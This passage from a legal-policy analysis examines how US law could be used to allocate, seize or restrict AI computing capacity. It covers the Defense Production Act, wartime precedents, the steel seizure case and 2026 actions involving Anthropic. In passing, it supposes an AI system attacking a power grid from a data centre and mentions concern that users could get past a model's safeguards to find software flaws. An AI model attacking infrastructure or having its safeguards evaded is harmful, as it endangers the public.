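The Plan probably made production smoother, but it came too late to explain most of the wartime boom. It went into partial operation on 1 April 1943 and full operation on 1 July (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). American munitions output had already grown enormously by then, and it peaked that November. The military had also cut its 1943 production programme from about $93 billion to $80 billion in late 1942, which reduced the demand for metal before the Plan allotted any. This timing leaves room to doubt the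 common textbook claim that the Plan broke the bottlenecks.

The government revived the Controlled Materials Plan for the Korean War under the Defense Production Act. From 1 July 1951 the Plan controlled steel, copper and aluminium for defence production, replacing what Time called a "tangle of stopgap priorities". Civilian manufacturers at first had to compete for whatever metal remained. Congress wrote the present limit on civilian controls in June 1953, so both versions of the Plan were developed without the findings that a President would have to make today.

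Compute resembles the three metals in that every AI project needs it and five companies own most of it. The hardest step to copy would be the first, estimating needs, which was difficult even for metals. In January 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* reported that nobody had found a reliable way to get the necessary facts, and compared estimates from agencies, from producers' order books and from the companies that used the metal. A shipyard could at least calculate from drawings how much steel a destroyer needed. An AI developer can budget for a planned training run, but most of its research compute goes to experiments, and it does not know in advance how many it will need. Every developer would also have good reason to exaggerate its needs.

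### Few uses since Korea

Baker wrote in 2021 that the government appeared not to have used the general allocation power since the Korean War, except to earmark airliners for military use in an emergency. In at least one other case, in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued a rule under the Act that barred exports of certain masks, respirators and medical gloves without its approval, so that it could keep them for American users. The rule let the government control where the goods went without buying them. Officials also used the separate energy power to direct energy sales during California's power crisis of 2000–2001.

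A newer case is closer to compute because it concerns a service. The Energy Secretary directed the oil company Sable Offshore to "prioritize and allocate pipeline transportation services" for oil from a field off California in the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026), issued on 13 March. The department was not buying the oil or the transport. The order also required Sable's customers to use the pipeline in preference to trucks or ships, and it had no end date. The company restarted operations the next day, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026).

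The pipeline order shows that the government is willing to use allocation for privately sold capacity. It is much weaker evidence for cases where the company is unwilling, because Sable had asked for the order so that federal law would override the California regulators blocking the pipeline. A cloud company forced to drop its best customer would be more likely to go to court. *Feds Gain Ground in Energy Permit Turf War With States* reports that federal judges have already disagreed about the scope of the Act in the Sable dispute.

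Baker also describes "soft" allocation, in which officials use priority orders and consultation to get materials to the users they prefer. The Biden administration got much of what it wanted for vaccine production this way. For compute, officials might achieve a good deal by telephoning five companies before anyone drafted an allocation order, and outsiders would see little of this.

### The Interior Department's new rules

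The Interior Department began building its own allocation system in December 2026. An executive order in September had given it powers over energy that the Energy Department had long held alone. The news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) that each department can now use these powers independently.

The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) sets out the procedures but does not itself allocate anything. This interim rule took effect on publication on 4 December, before the 60-day public comment period. The department copied the Energy Department's rules with minor changes, so the rule has the same three kinds of allocation order that Commerce uses.

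The main allocation power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, but a 1975 law keeps the energy power in section 4511(c) in force even if the rest of the Act lapses. The Interior rule covers the two powers in separate parts, so the department could lose half of its new system within a week and keep the other half.

The rule covers energy and gives Interior no authority over chips, but it shows how quickly an agency can prepare. Interior had working procedures about three months after receiving the power, mostly by copying. For compute, even that delay is unnecessary because Commerce already has its rules.

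### Five cloud operators and one project

Suppose five cloud operators together run a million AI chips, all rented out. A military AI project needs 200,000 of them for three months, and the Commerce Department has prepared its plan and obtained any required findings.

With a set-aside, the department could make each operator reserve a fifth of its chips. The operators would have to clear tenants off those chips by the start date, but the project would get nothing until somebody placed rated orders and paid for them. If the orders covered only 150,000 of the 200,000 reserved chips, the other 50,000 would sit idle, at a cost of $3 million a day in lost rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. The set-aside would be fair to the operators, but it would spread the project's chips across five companies, which would be bad for one large training run.

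A directive could solve that problem. The department could order the largest operator, A, to divert 200,000 of its 400,000 chips to the project in a single block. With that order alone, A would lose half its civilian business while the other four operators lost none, which looks disproportionate under the department's own rules. So the department might also direct the other four to supply A with 120,000 chips to serve its own customers. Every operator would then keep 80 per cent of its civilian business.

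| Operator | Total chips | Set-aside: reserved for rated orders | Directive: diverted to the project | Directive: supplied to A for its customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 | – |
| B | 250,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| C | 150,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| D | 120,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 24,000 |
| E | 80,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 |

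Allotments would divide the chips by use instead of by operator. Say that other AI developers' training and research now takes 400,000 chips, commercial services 500,000, and hospitals and universities 100,000. The department might allot 200,000 to the project, 250,000 to other developers (150,000 fewer than now), 450,000 to commercial services (50,000 fewer) and the same 100,000 to hospitals and universities. As in the Controlled Materials Plan, each group would then have to divide its own share.

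An allotment only sets a maximum, so the department would probably also need a directive telling operators to serve only customers who held one. The rule defines an allotment as the maximum authorised "for a specific use to promote the national defense". If the use itself has to promote the national defence, the department could not allot chips to an ordinary chatbot company and would have to limit that company's share by directive.

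These orders also differ in how clearly they require the findings. If the government reserves a fifth of the chips for defence, operators can still sell the other 800,000 as they like, so the government could argue that it is not controlling the civilian market. This argument would be hard to make if the government set a quota for every class of user.

### Could allocation ban other large training runs?

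A government that can allocate compute might give rival developers none. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses how the United States might run a single government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Act might allow a "de-facto ban" on frontier training runs elsewhere, because the project would monopolise the compute they needed. The result could be similar to nationalisation, without the government having to take over any company. She adds that the feasibility of such measures is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

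The footnote relies on the wrong part of the Act. The wording it quotes, about controlling the distribution of supplies "in the marketplace", comes from section 4511(c), on energy. That section says the President may not do this without making findings. The argument has to rest instead on the general power in section 4511(a), which is broad enough to support it but is subject to the limits in section 4511(b).

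Monopolising compute would also be a very wasteful way to stop other training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned roughly 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose a large run needs 100,000 of them for a few months. If the government took 90 per cent of the hyperscalers' chips, the remaining 1.1 million would be enough for eleven such runs at once. To stop every rival run, the government would have to take nearly all the chips and shut down most other uses of AI.

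A directive could achieve the same result with far less disruption. The Commerce rules let the department forbid the use of selected services or facilities, so it might forbid any training run above a certain size outside the favoured project. The operators would keep their chips and could rent them out for anything else. The government did something similar in February 1942, when it stopped the production of civilian cars. The carmakers kept ownership of their factories and turned to military work. That order rested on older wartime powers, but a ban on training runs would need the same form.

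The legal difficulty is that allocation exists to deal with shortages. The department may use it only when supply is too small for defence needs or when priority orders would seriously damage the economy. Once the favoured project had all the chips it could use, a ban on everyone else's training would no longer divide a scarce supply. The government would be suppressing competition, or perhaps preventing a danger, and would need a different justification. The second finding supports this reading, since it treats control of the market as a way to spare civilians hardship. A President could argue that rival training runs in themselves threaten the national defence, and the words "necessary or appropriate" leave room for that argument, but using the power this way would go well beyond what the government did with steel.

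The rule on fair treatment protects suppliers from losing too much of the civilian market, so it helps rival developers less than they might expect. An AI company that rents all its chips is a customer, not a supplier, and the department could cut its share to nothing while treating every cloud operator equally. A developer with its own data centres would have a somewhat better claim, particularly if it also rented some of them out.

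A ban would be harder to enforce than stopping a car factory. Developers now do much of their training by having a model produce answers and then adjusting the model according to how good the answers are. From outside a data centre, this can look much like serving customers. A developer could also split its work into many smaller experiments or rent chips abroad from foreign companies, which American allocation orders do not bind. A ban would therefore work best against very large runs at known American sites, and smaller experiments would be much harder to stop.

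## Seizure, and control through chips and electricity

Requisition goes further than a priority or allocation order because the government takes over the property itself. Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the President take equipment, materials and facilities for the national defence, but only if the need was immediate, there was no other source of supply, and the government had exhausted other ways to get the property on fair terms. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953, as Nicastro (2024) told a House committee, and has not restored it. A President would therefore need another law to seize a data centre.

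### Seizing a plant that refuses an order

The closest substitute is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a law mostly about conscription. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*, lets the President order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy. The President need only decide that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, even without a war or a declared emergency.

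A firm that receives such an order must give it whatever precedence the President sets. If the firm refuses or fails to deliver, the President may take immediate possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" belonging to the firm and operate it through a government agency, paying a fair rent. Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Both maximums are higher than under the Defense Production Act.

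Section 18 fits chip factories well. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, has a plant in Arizona that clearly produces articles. Nvidia would be a poor target because it designs chips but operates no chip factories.

The seizure power fits data centres much less well, since a cloud company sells a service rather than an article. The Defense Department might try to get round this by ordering a trained AI model, calling it an article, and seizing the data centre if the company refused to make it. But Congress listed services separately from materials in the Defense Production Act, which suggests that it names services when it means to include them.

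Section 18 is also slow for large orders. If an order would cost more than $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees of both Houses and wait 60 days. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $25 million rents 100,000 chips for 100 hours, or just over four days, so any order big enough to matter would have to wait. Longer recesses don't count towards the 60 days, so the wait could last several months. The law also lets either House block the order during that time. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one House alone cannot veto executive action, so this power is probably void, though the notice and waiting requirements may still be valid.

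A similar law without the delay, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the President seize a plant that refuses an order if the plant makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or could readily be converted to make them. A data centre manufactures nothing in the ordinary sense, so the government would again have to argue that a trained model is a kind of supply.

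The government could use either law to favour a single military project, because a seized plant makes whatever the government has ordered. But a firm can always avoid seizure by filling the order, so these powers would mostly serve as a threat to make firms accept contracts.

### Emergency powers over communications and foreign property

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications facilities or put them under the control of a government department, with compensation. The President can do this to radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but to "wire communication", which includes cable and fibre, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

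The Act defines wire communication as sending signals by wire or cable, together with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". This clearly includes a fibre line into a data centre. It probably does not include the AI chips inside, because a cluster sends data in order to compute, so the computing is hardly incidental to the transmission. The most likely use of section 706 would be to cut a site's connections. That would stop a company from serving its customers, but its engineers could keep training models on site. Section 706 is therefore better suited to hindering a developer than to giving anyone else its chips.

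The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Before using it, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President may then block or control dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The President may take ownership of the property only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and the owner is a foreign person, organisation or country involved in the hostilities or attack.

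IEEPA does not cover an American data centre whose owners, lenders and tenants are all American. But many AI data centres have some foreign involvement. A Gulf investment fund might own part of one, or a Chinese firm might rent some of its chips, and the government could then argue that IEEPA covers at least that interest. It could certainly forbid the Chinese firm from continuing to rent the chips. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

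Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to run the whole cluster for an American project would be a big step. The emergency must concern a foreign threat, and the President may use the powers only to deal with that threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include tariffs, so the justices seem unlikely to find a power over domestic industry in its general wording. IEEPA works well for excluding foreign users, but the decision about who gets the chips they were using would have to be made some other way.

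### The steel seizure of 1952

If none of these statutes fits, a President might claim that the Constitution itself grants the power to seize a data centre. President Truman tried this with the steel industry.

In early 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea and controlling wages and prices. The steelworkers' contracts had expired at the end of 1951. In March a federal wage board recommended a raise, which the companies would accept only if they could charge about $12 a ton more for steel. Federal price controllers would allow far less, and the union called a strike for 9 April. On the evening of 8 April President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

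Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a stoppage, not to redirect their steel, and little changed inside them. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to manage the mills for the government, and the mills kept making steel for the same customers.

Truman could have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to ask a court to postpone the strike for 80 days, but the union had already put it off for 99 days at his request. Section 18 and Title II, which was then still in force, both allowed seizure under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and told the Supreme Court that the Title II procedure was too cumbersome. Truman relied instead on his general constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. He twice reported to Congress and invited it to act, but it took no action.

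The companies sued. A district judge ruled against the seizure on 29 April, an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the Supreme Court took the case at once. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, it ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a President's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no statute authorised this seizure. He also found that the commander in chief's authority over the armed forces did not extend to private factories at home, and that deciding when the government may take them was up to Congress.

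Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. The settlement gave them a raise and let the companies charge $5.20 more per ton.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest. It includes his own powers and everything Congress can delegate.
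- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where he and Congress may share authority. The outcome then tends to depend on events more than on abstract theories of law.
- If the action goes against the express or implied will of Congress, the President's power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold it only by finding that Congress may not interfere in the matter at all.

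Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already passed laws on how the government could get industrial property and Truman had bypassed them.

### Jackson's categories and a seized AI cluster

Suppose a President orders the Commerce Department to take over a cluster of 100,000 chips and run a government AI project on it.

If the President can point to a statute, the action falls in Jackson's strongest category, and the argument is about whether the statute's conditions are met. Section 18 would support seizing a chip factory that had refused a valid military order. If the government seized a data centre, the company would argue that nobody had ordered an article or a material from it, and it would have a good chance of winning.

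If no statute authorised a seizure, government lawyers would try to place it in the zone of twilight. They could argue that Congress has never considered whether a President may seize AI chips, and that letting Title II lapse is different from forbidding seizure. They would probably cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let Presidents Carter and Reagan suspend private claims against Iran. No statute directly authorised the suspension, but Congress had long tolerated similar settlements.

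That argument looks weak. No comparable practice exists for seizing computing capacity. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act dozens of times without restoring Title II, and it has kept two seizure laws whose conditions this hypothetical seizure would not meet. Similar facts led Jackson to put the steel seizure in the weakest category.

The government would have a stronger case for seizing a cluster if the owner had broken a defence contract. In June 1941 President Roosevelt seized a strike-bound aircraft plant in California, and Jackson, then Attorney General, defended the seizure. When Truman's lawyers later cited that seizure against him, Jackson answered that the aircraft company had binding contracts to supply the government, that Congress had already authorised the seizure of plants that refused defence orders, and that the owners had all but consented. If an AI company welcomed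 a takeover, the courts would likewise have little to decide.

Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, accepted that a President has some power to act in a grave emergency when Congress has provided no procedure. If an AI system were attacking a power grid from a known data centre, a court might well accept a brief seizure to stop it. The emergency would not justify keeping the chips afterwards for a government project.

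Even an unlawful seizure could achieve a good deal before a court ended it. The Supreme Court ruled remarkably quickly on Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but that still took 55 days. In 55 days, 100,000 chips provide 132 million chip-hours, which is more than what 50,000 chips provide in 90 days. The government would still need people who knew how to run the cluster. Truman had the steel companies' managers to run the mills, and without similar cooperation a seized cluster might do little useful work for weeks.

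Congress has already authorised allocation orders, which can divert much of the same capacity, so officials have little reason to test *Youngstown* unless the Defense Production Act has lapsed.

### The June 2026 order against two AI models

Governments can also affect who gets ahead in AI by restricting exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most American export controls, can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

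On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

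The government worried that users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without it. The head of the export-control bureau later defended the letter before Congress, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported.

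Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

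The legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used this rule to cover every foreigner in the world.

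It was also unclear whether anything had been exported. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the model's internal numbers. The government's best reply is that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this because, under the same rules, releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

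If using a computer over the internet is not an export, a Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a third country without needing an American licence for the use itself. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress doubts the department has that power now.

The June order took two models off the market but did not reassign the chips that had been running them, which Anthropic could presumably use for its older models or for research. An order of this kind therefore holds back a developer without redirecting its compute. Commerce can still license one developer and refuse another, or choose which customers may use a model. The clause on foreign employees could be especially damaging, because a laboratory would struggle to improve its best model if many of its researchers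 could not access it.

Export controls on chips can help domestic buyers as a group. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. It would not have ranked American customers against each other. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December.

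### Emergency orders over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, passed in 1935, gives the Energy Secretary broad temporary control over the electricity system. In a war, or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a power shortage, the Secretary may order whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 in which the Energy Department used this authority, 23 of them caused by weather. Most orders told particular power stations to run.

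In 2026 the Energy Department began to include electricity customers in its orders. Data centres and other large sites usually have backup generators or batteries. In January Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would issue orders letting them call on this equipment in emergencies. Seven operators obtained such orders that winter, and the department issued seven more over the summer.

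An order in October covered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. The region contains many of the country's data centres. PJM requested the order on 11 October, when power stations and transmission lines were out of service for autumn maintenance and it expected high demand. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced the order the next day. From 13 to 16 October, PJM could direct backup generators to run as a last resort before or while cutting off customers. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that this applied to "large-load customers", the industry's term for very big users of electricity.

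The effect on computing may be small. For example, if PJM tells a data centre that uses 1,000 megawatts to run its 400 megawatts of backup generators, the site draws only 600 megawatts from the grid and all its chips keep working. Homes and other businesses can use the other 400 megawatts. The company uses up fuel and puts some wear on its generators, but PJM has no say over which AI models the chips train or serve. If the shortage gets worse anyway, PJM may have to cut some customers off completely, and a site with too little backup would then have to shut down part of its cluster.

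A similar order for PJM in July, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), exempts backup equipment that serves a critical need, such as equipment at defence sites, hospitals and emergency call centres. A military AI project could probably claim this exemption while nearby commercial developers ran their generators. This would save the project some money and keep its backup in reserve, but the advantage would be minor over a few days of hot weather.

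Section 202(c) includes "delivery", so the Energy Secretary could in theory go further and order a utility to send power to a particular data centre before other customers, or to reduce supply to a rival's site. No order of this kind is publicly known. Electricity also differs from chips because a power station kept open for one data centre feeds a shared grid and helps every other user in the area. A developer with its own gas turbines, as at Colossus 2, would be harder to favour or restrict.

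A court ruling in September 2026 makes a long-term order of this sort less likely to survive a legal challenge. Since May 2025 the department had repeatedly ordered the J.H. Campbell plant, a coal-fired power station in Michigan, to stay open past its planned retirement. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down one of these orders, holding that section 202(c) covers only risks to the grid that need an immediate response from the department. The retirement of an old plant after years of planning did not qualify. Falling behind another country in AI over several years seems even less likely to qualify. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) argues more broadly that the Campbell orders use a law meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to move decisions from expert regulators to the President.

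The ruling did not close the plant. The department issued its seventh order for Campbell on 13 November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The owner said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. The first court decision on any of the retirement orders came 16 months after the first order. A 90-day order cutting a rival developer's power could end a training run long before a judge ruled on the order, unless the developer persuaded a court to suspend it at the start.

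## How far a US order could lawfully go

No court has ruled on whether the President may order a private company to give computing capacity to an AI project. The argument that this would be lawful has four steps:

1. The AI project serves the national defence.
2. The Defense Production Act covers computing capacity.
3. The order is a valid priority order or allocation order.
4. Nothing in the Constitution forbids the order.

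A company that wanted to resist would need to break only one of these.

### Does the project serve the national defence?

A project for the armed forces plainly counts as national defence under the Defense Production Act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the Act's definition covers fewer civilian projects than recent Presidents have assumed. On this reading, a shortage in one industry counts only if it has wider consequences for defence. The orders that kept meat plants open in 2020 and sped up baby formula production in 2022 therefore went too far, and a general worry about technological competition would not justify an order. Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington required a clear "nexus", or connection, between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute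 behind it.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thinks courts have little power to review such an order. The Act lets the President allocate resources to the extent "he shall deem necessary or appropriate", and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court held that similar wording about dismissing CIA employees gave judges no standard to apply. But the statute in *Reich* also let the President do what he "shall deem necessary", and the court still reviewed his order.

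The two decisions are compatible if the President decides how badly the country needs a measure and the courts decide whether its purpose falls within the Act. The government would then easily win a case about a project to protect military networks, but might lose one about a project to build a better commercial chatbot than China's. Cases between these are harder to predict. Baker, in a paper for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, suggests that the allocation power might suit an emergency such as a war or another country's "AI breakout". Mehra would probably want evidence of a specific threat first.

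### Does the Act cover compute?

Chips, rented computing and data centres fit the Act's definitions of materials, services and facilities fairly well, so a challenger would do better to argue that such general words cannot support so large a power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the history and breadth of the power an agency claimed. The history would weaken the government's case here, because Presidents have barely used the general allocation power since the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, cites the Supreme Court's decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs as a recent use of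 the doctrine.

The government's best argument is that the Defense Production Act is expressly a law for directing industry, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) quotes the Senate committee that reported the bill in 1950. The committee expected Presidents to use these powers to stop the production of an item, bar a material from particular uses, divert an industry from one product to another, and allocate productive facilities. Moving chips from advertising to a defence project looks much like these examples.

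Mehra adds that the doctrine has less force where the President also has constitutional powers of his own, as in foreign affairs. Mehra made that argument in January 2025, and the tariff decision has since weakened it, because the President lost even though tariffs are closely tied to foreign affairs.

Whether an order was lawful would probably depend on its scale. An order for 50,000 chips under a defence contract resembles ordinary procurement, while one for most of the hyperscalers' capacity would look much more like a use of the sweeping powers that the Supreme Court has refused to find in old statutes.

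### Is the order a priority or an allocation?

Some federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, interpret the Act as letting them force a company to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks the text does not give them this power. If Congress had meant to allow this, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules partly support him because they include an exception for things a firm does not supply. But Commerce can override that exception, so a company determined to refuse would have to rely on the Act itself.

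Baker's limit does little to protect a cloud company, because renting out chips is its ordinary business and the government would only be asking to be served first. The limit matters when officials want something new, such as a custom model.

The Office of Legal Counsel, however, takes the view that allocation extends to compelling production. Dodge and Tucker disagree about this in their joint paper. Dodge, who wants the government to use the Act to build a public cloud, doubts that the Act's text and history allow "dragooning" companies into new production, while Tucker thinks they do.

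The recent precedents don't settle how far an order could go, because the companies were mostly willing. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm, and it accepted a $489 million contract without going to court. The meat industry asked for the order that kept its plants open. Two federal district courts later accepted that order as valid in lawsuits over workers who caught COVID-19 at Tyson Foods plants, but Tyson was relying on the order as a defence. An AI company that refused to build something new would present a much harder case.

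### Does the Constitution stand in the way?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This makes an order more expensive but does not forbid it. A cloud company that fills a rated order receives its usual price, so it would have little to claim. The customer who loses the chips is worse off, since it cannot sue the cloud company for the delay.

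Two Supreme Court cases arising from the First World War suggest when that customer could claim from the government instead. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate. Omnia, another firm, had a contract to buy some of it at well below the market price. The Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing. The government also requisitioned the electricity produced by a power company at Niagara Falls. This cut off the water that the International Paper Company leased to run its mill. In 1931 the Court held that the right to the water was property and that the government had to pay for it.

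A developer that leases a whole data hall could compare itself to International Paper, but one that buys chip-hours through an ordinary cloud contract looks more like Omnia and might not receive compensation from anyone.

The government might also be able to ban large training runs without paying compensation. The War Production Board closed the country's gold mines in 1942 to free miners and equipment for other work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

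Free speech is a weaker objection to an order for chips than to an order about models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment does not cover the hardware. They think the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the weights (the numbers that training produces). The Supreme Court has not decided either point.

A developer that lost its chips might challenge the order under the First Amendment, comparing itself to a newspaper that had lost its newsprint. The government limited newspapers' use of paper during the Second World War, and a general rule for sharing scarce compute would probably survive a challenge today. An order that took chips from one developer because officials disliked its public statements would be much more vulnerable, since the amendment forbids the government to retaliate against a company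 for its speech.

### The 2023 reporting order

The federal government has used the Act to compel AI developers once, and only to obtain information. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the results of safety tests on the resulting models, and how they protected the weights. It also required them to report the location and size of any cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second (about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed), information that officials would need to allocate compute.

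The order relied on Title VII, which lets the President collect information to enforce the Act or to study the country's industrial base. Mehra argues that the order served neither purpose. The order cited fraud, discrimination and job losses, while Presidents had historically used the Act to deal with shortages of physical goods. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply.

This is a good objection to demanding safety-test results, from which officials would learn little about industrial capacity. It is weaker against the cluster reports, because the number and location of large clusters is an obvious subject for a study of the country's industrial base. The point about supply is also less convincing for compute since rental prices rose in 2026.

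No court ruled on the order before President Trump revoked it. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But a company that reports on its cluster can still use it, so the precedent offers little support for taking compute away.

### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth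 threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company refused. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, separately analysed two things the government might have been asking for. The first was the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it sold nobody a version without them. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

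Anthropic already sold national security customers a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, called Claude Gov, according to *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker. That might have helped the government, because a court might infer that the restrictions were terms of sale, which the company could change for a particular buyer, rather than part of the product.

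The other possible demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it would no longer refuse such tasks. This looks much more like ordering a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item". Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders that gave it no specific power to compel production, so the government would be in a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. But the free-speech problem is most serious for retraining, because a company's decisions about what its model will and will not do may count as editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection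 of content is protected speech, though several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

The Defense Department did not invoke the Act. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is hard to call a supplier a risk while claiming its product is so essential that the government must compel access to it.

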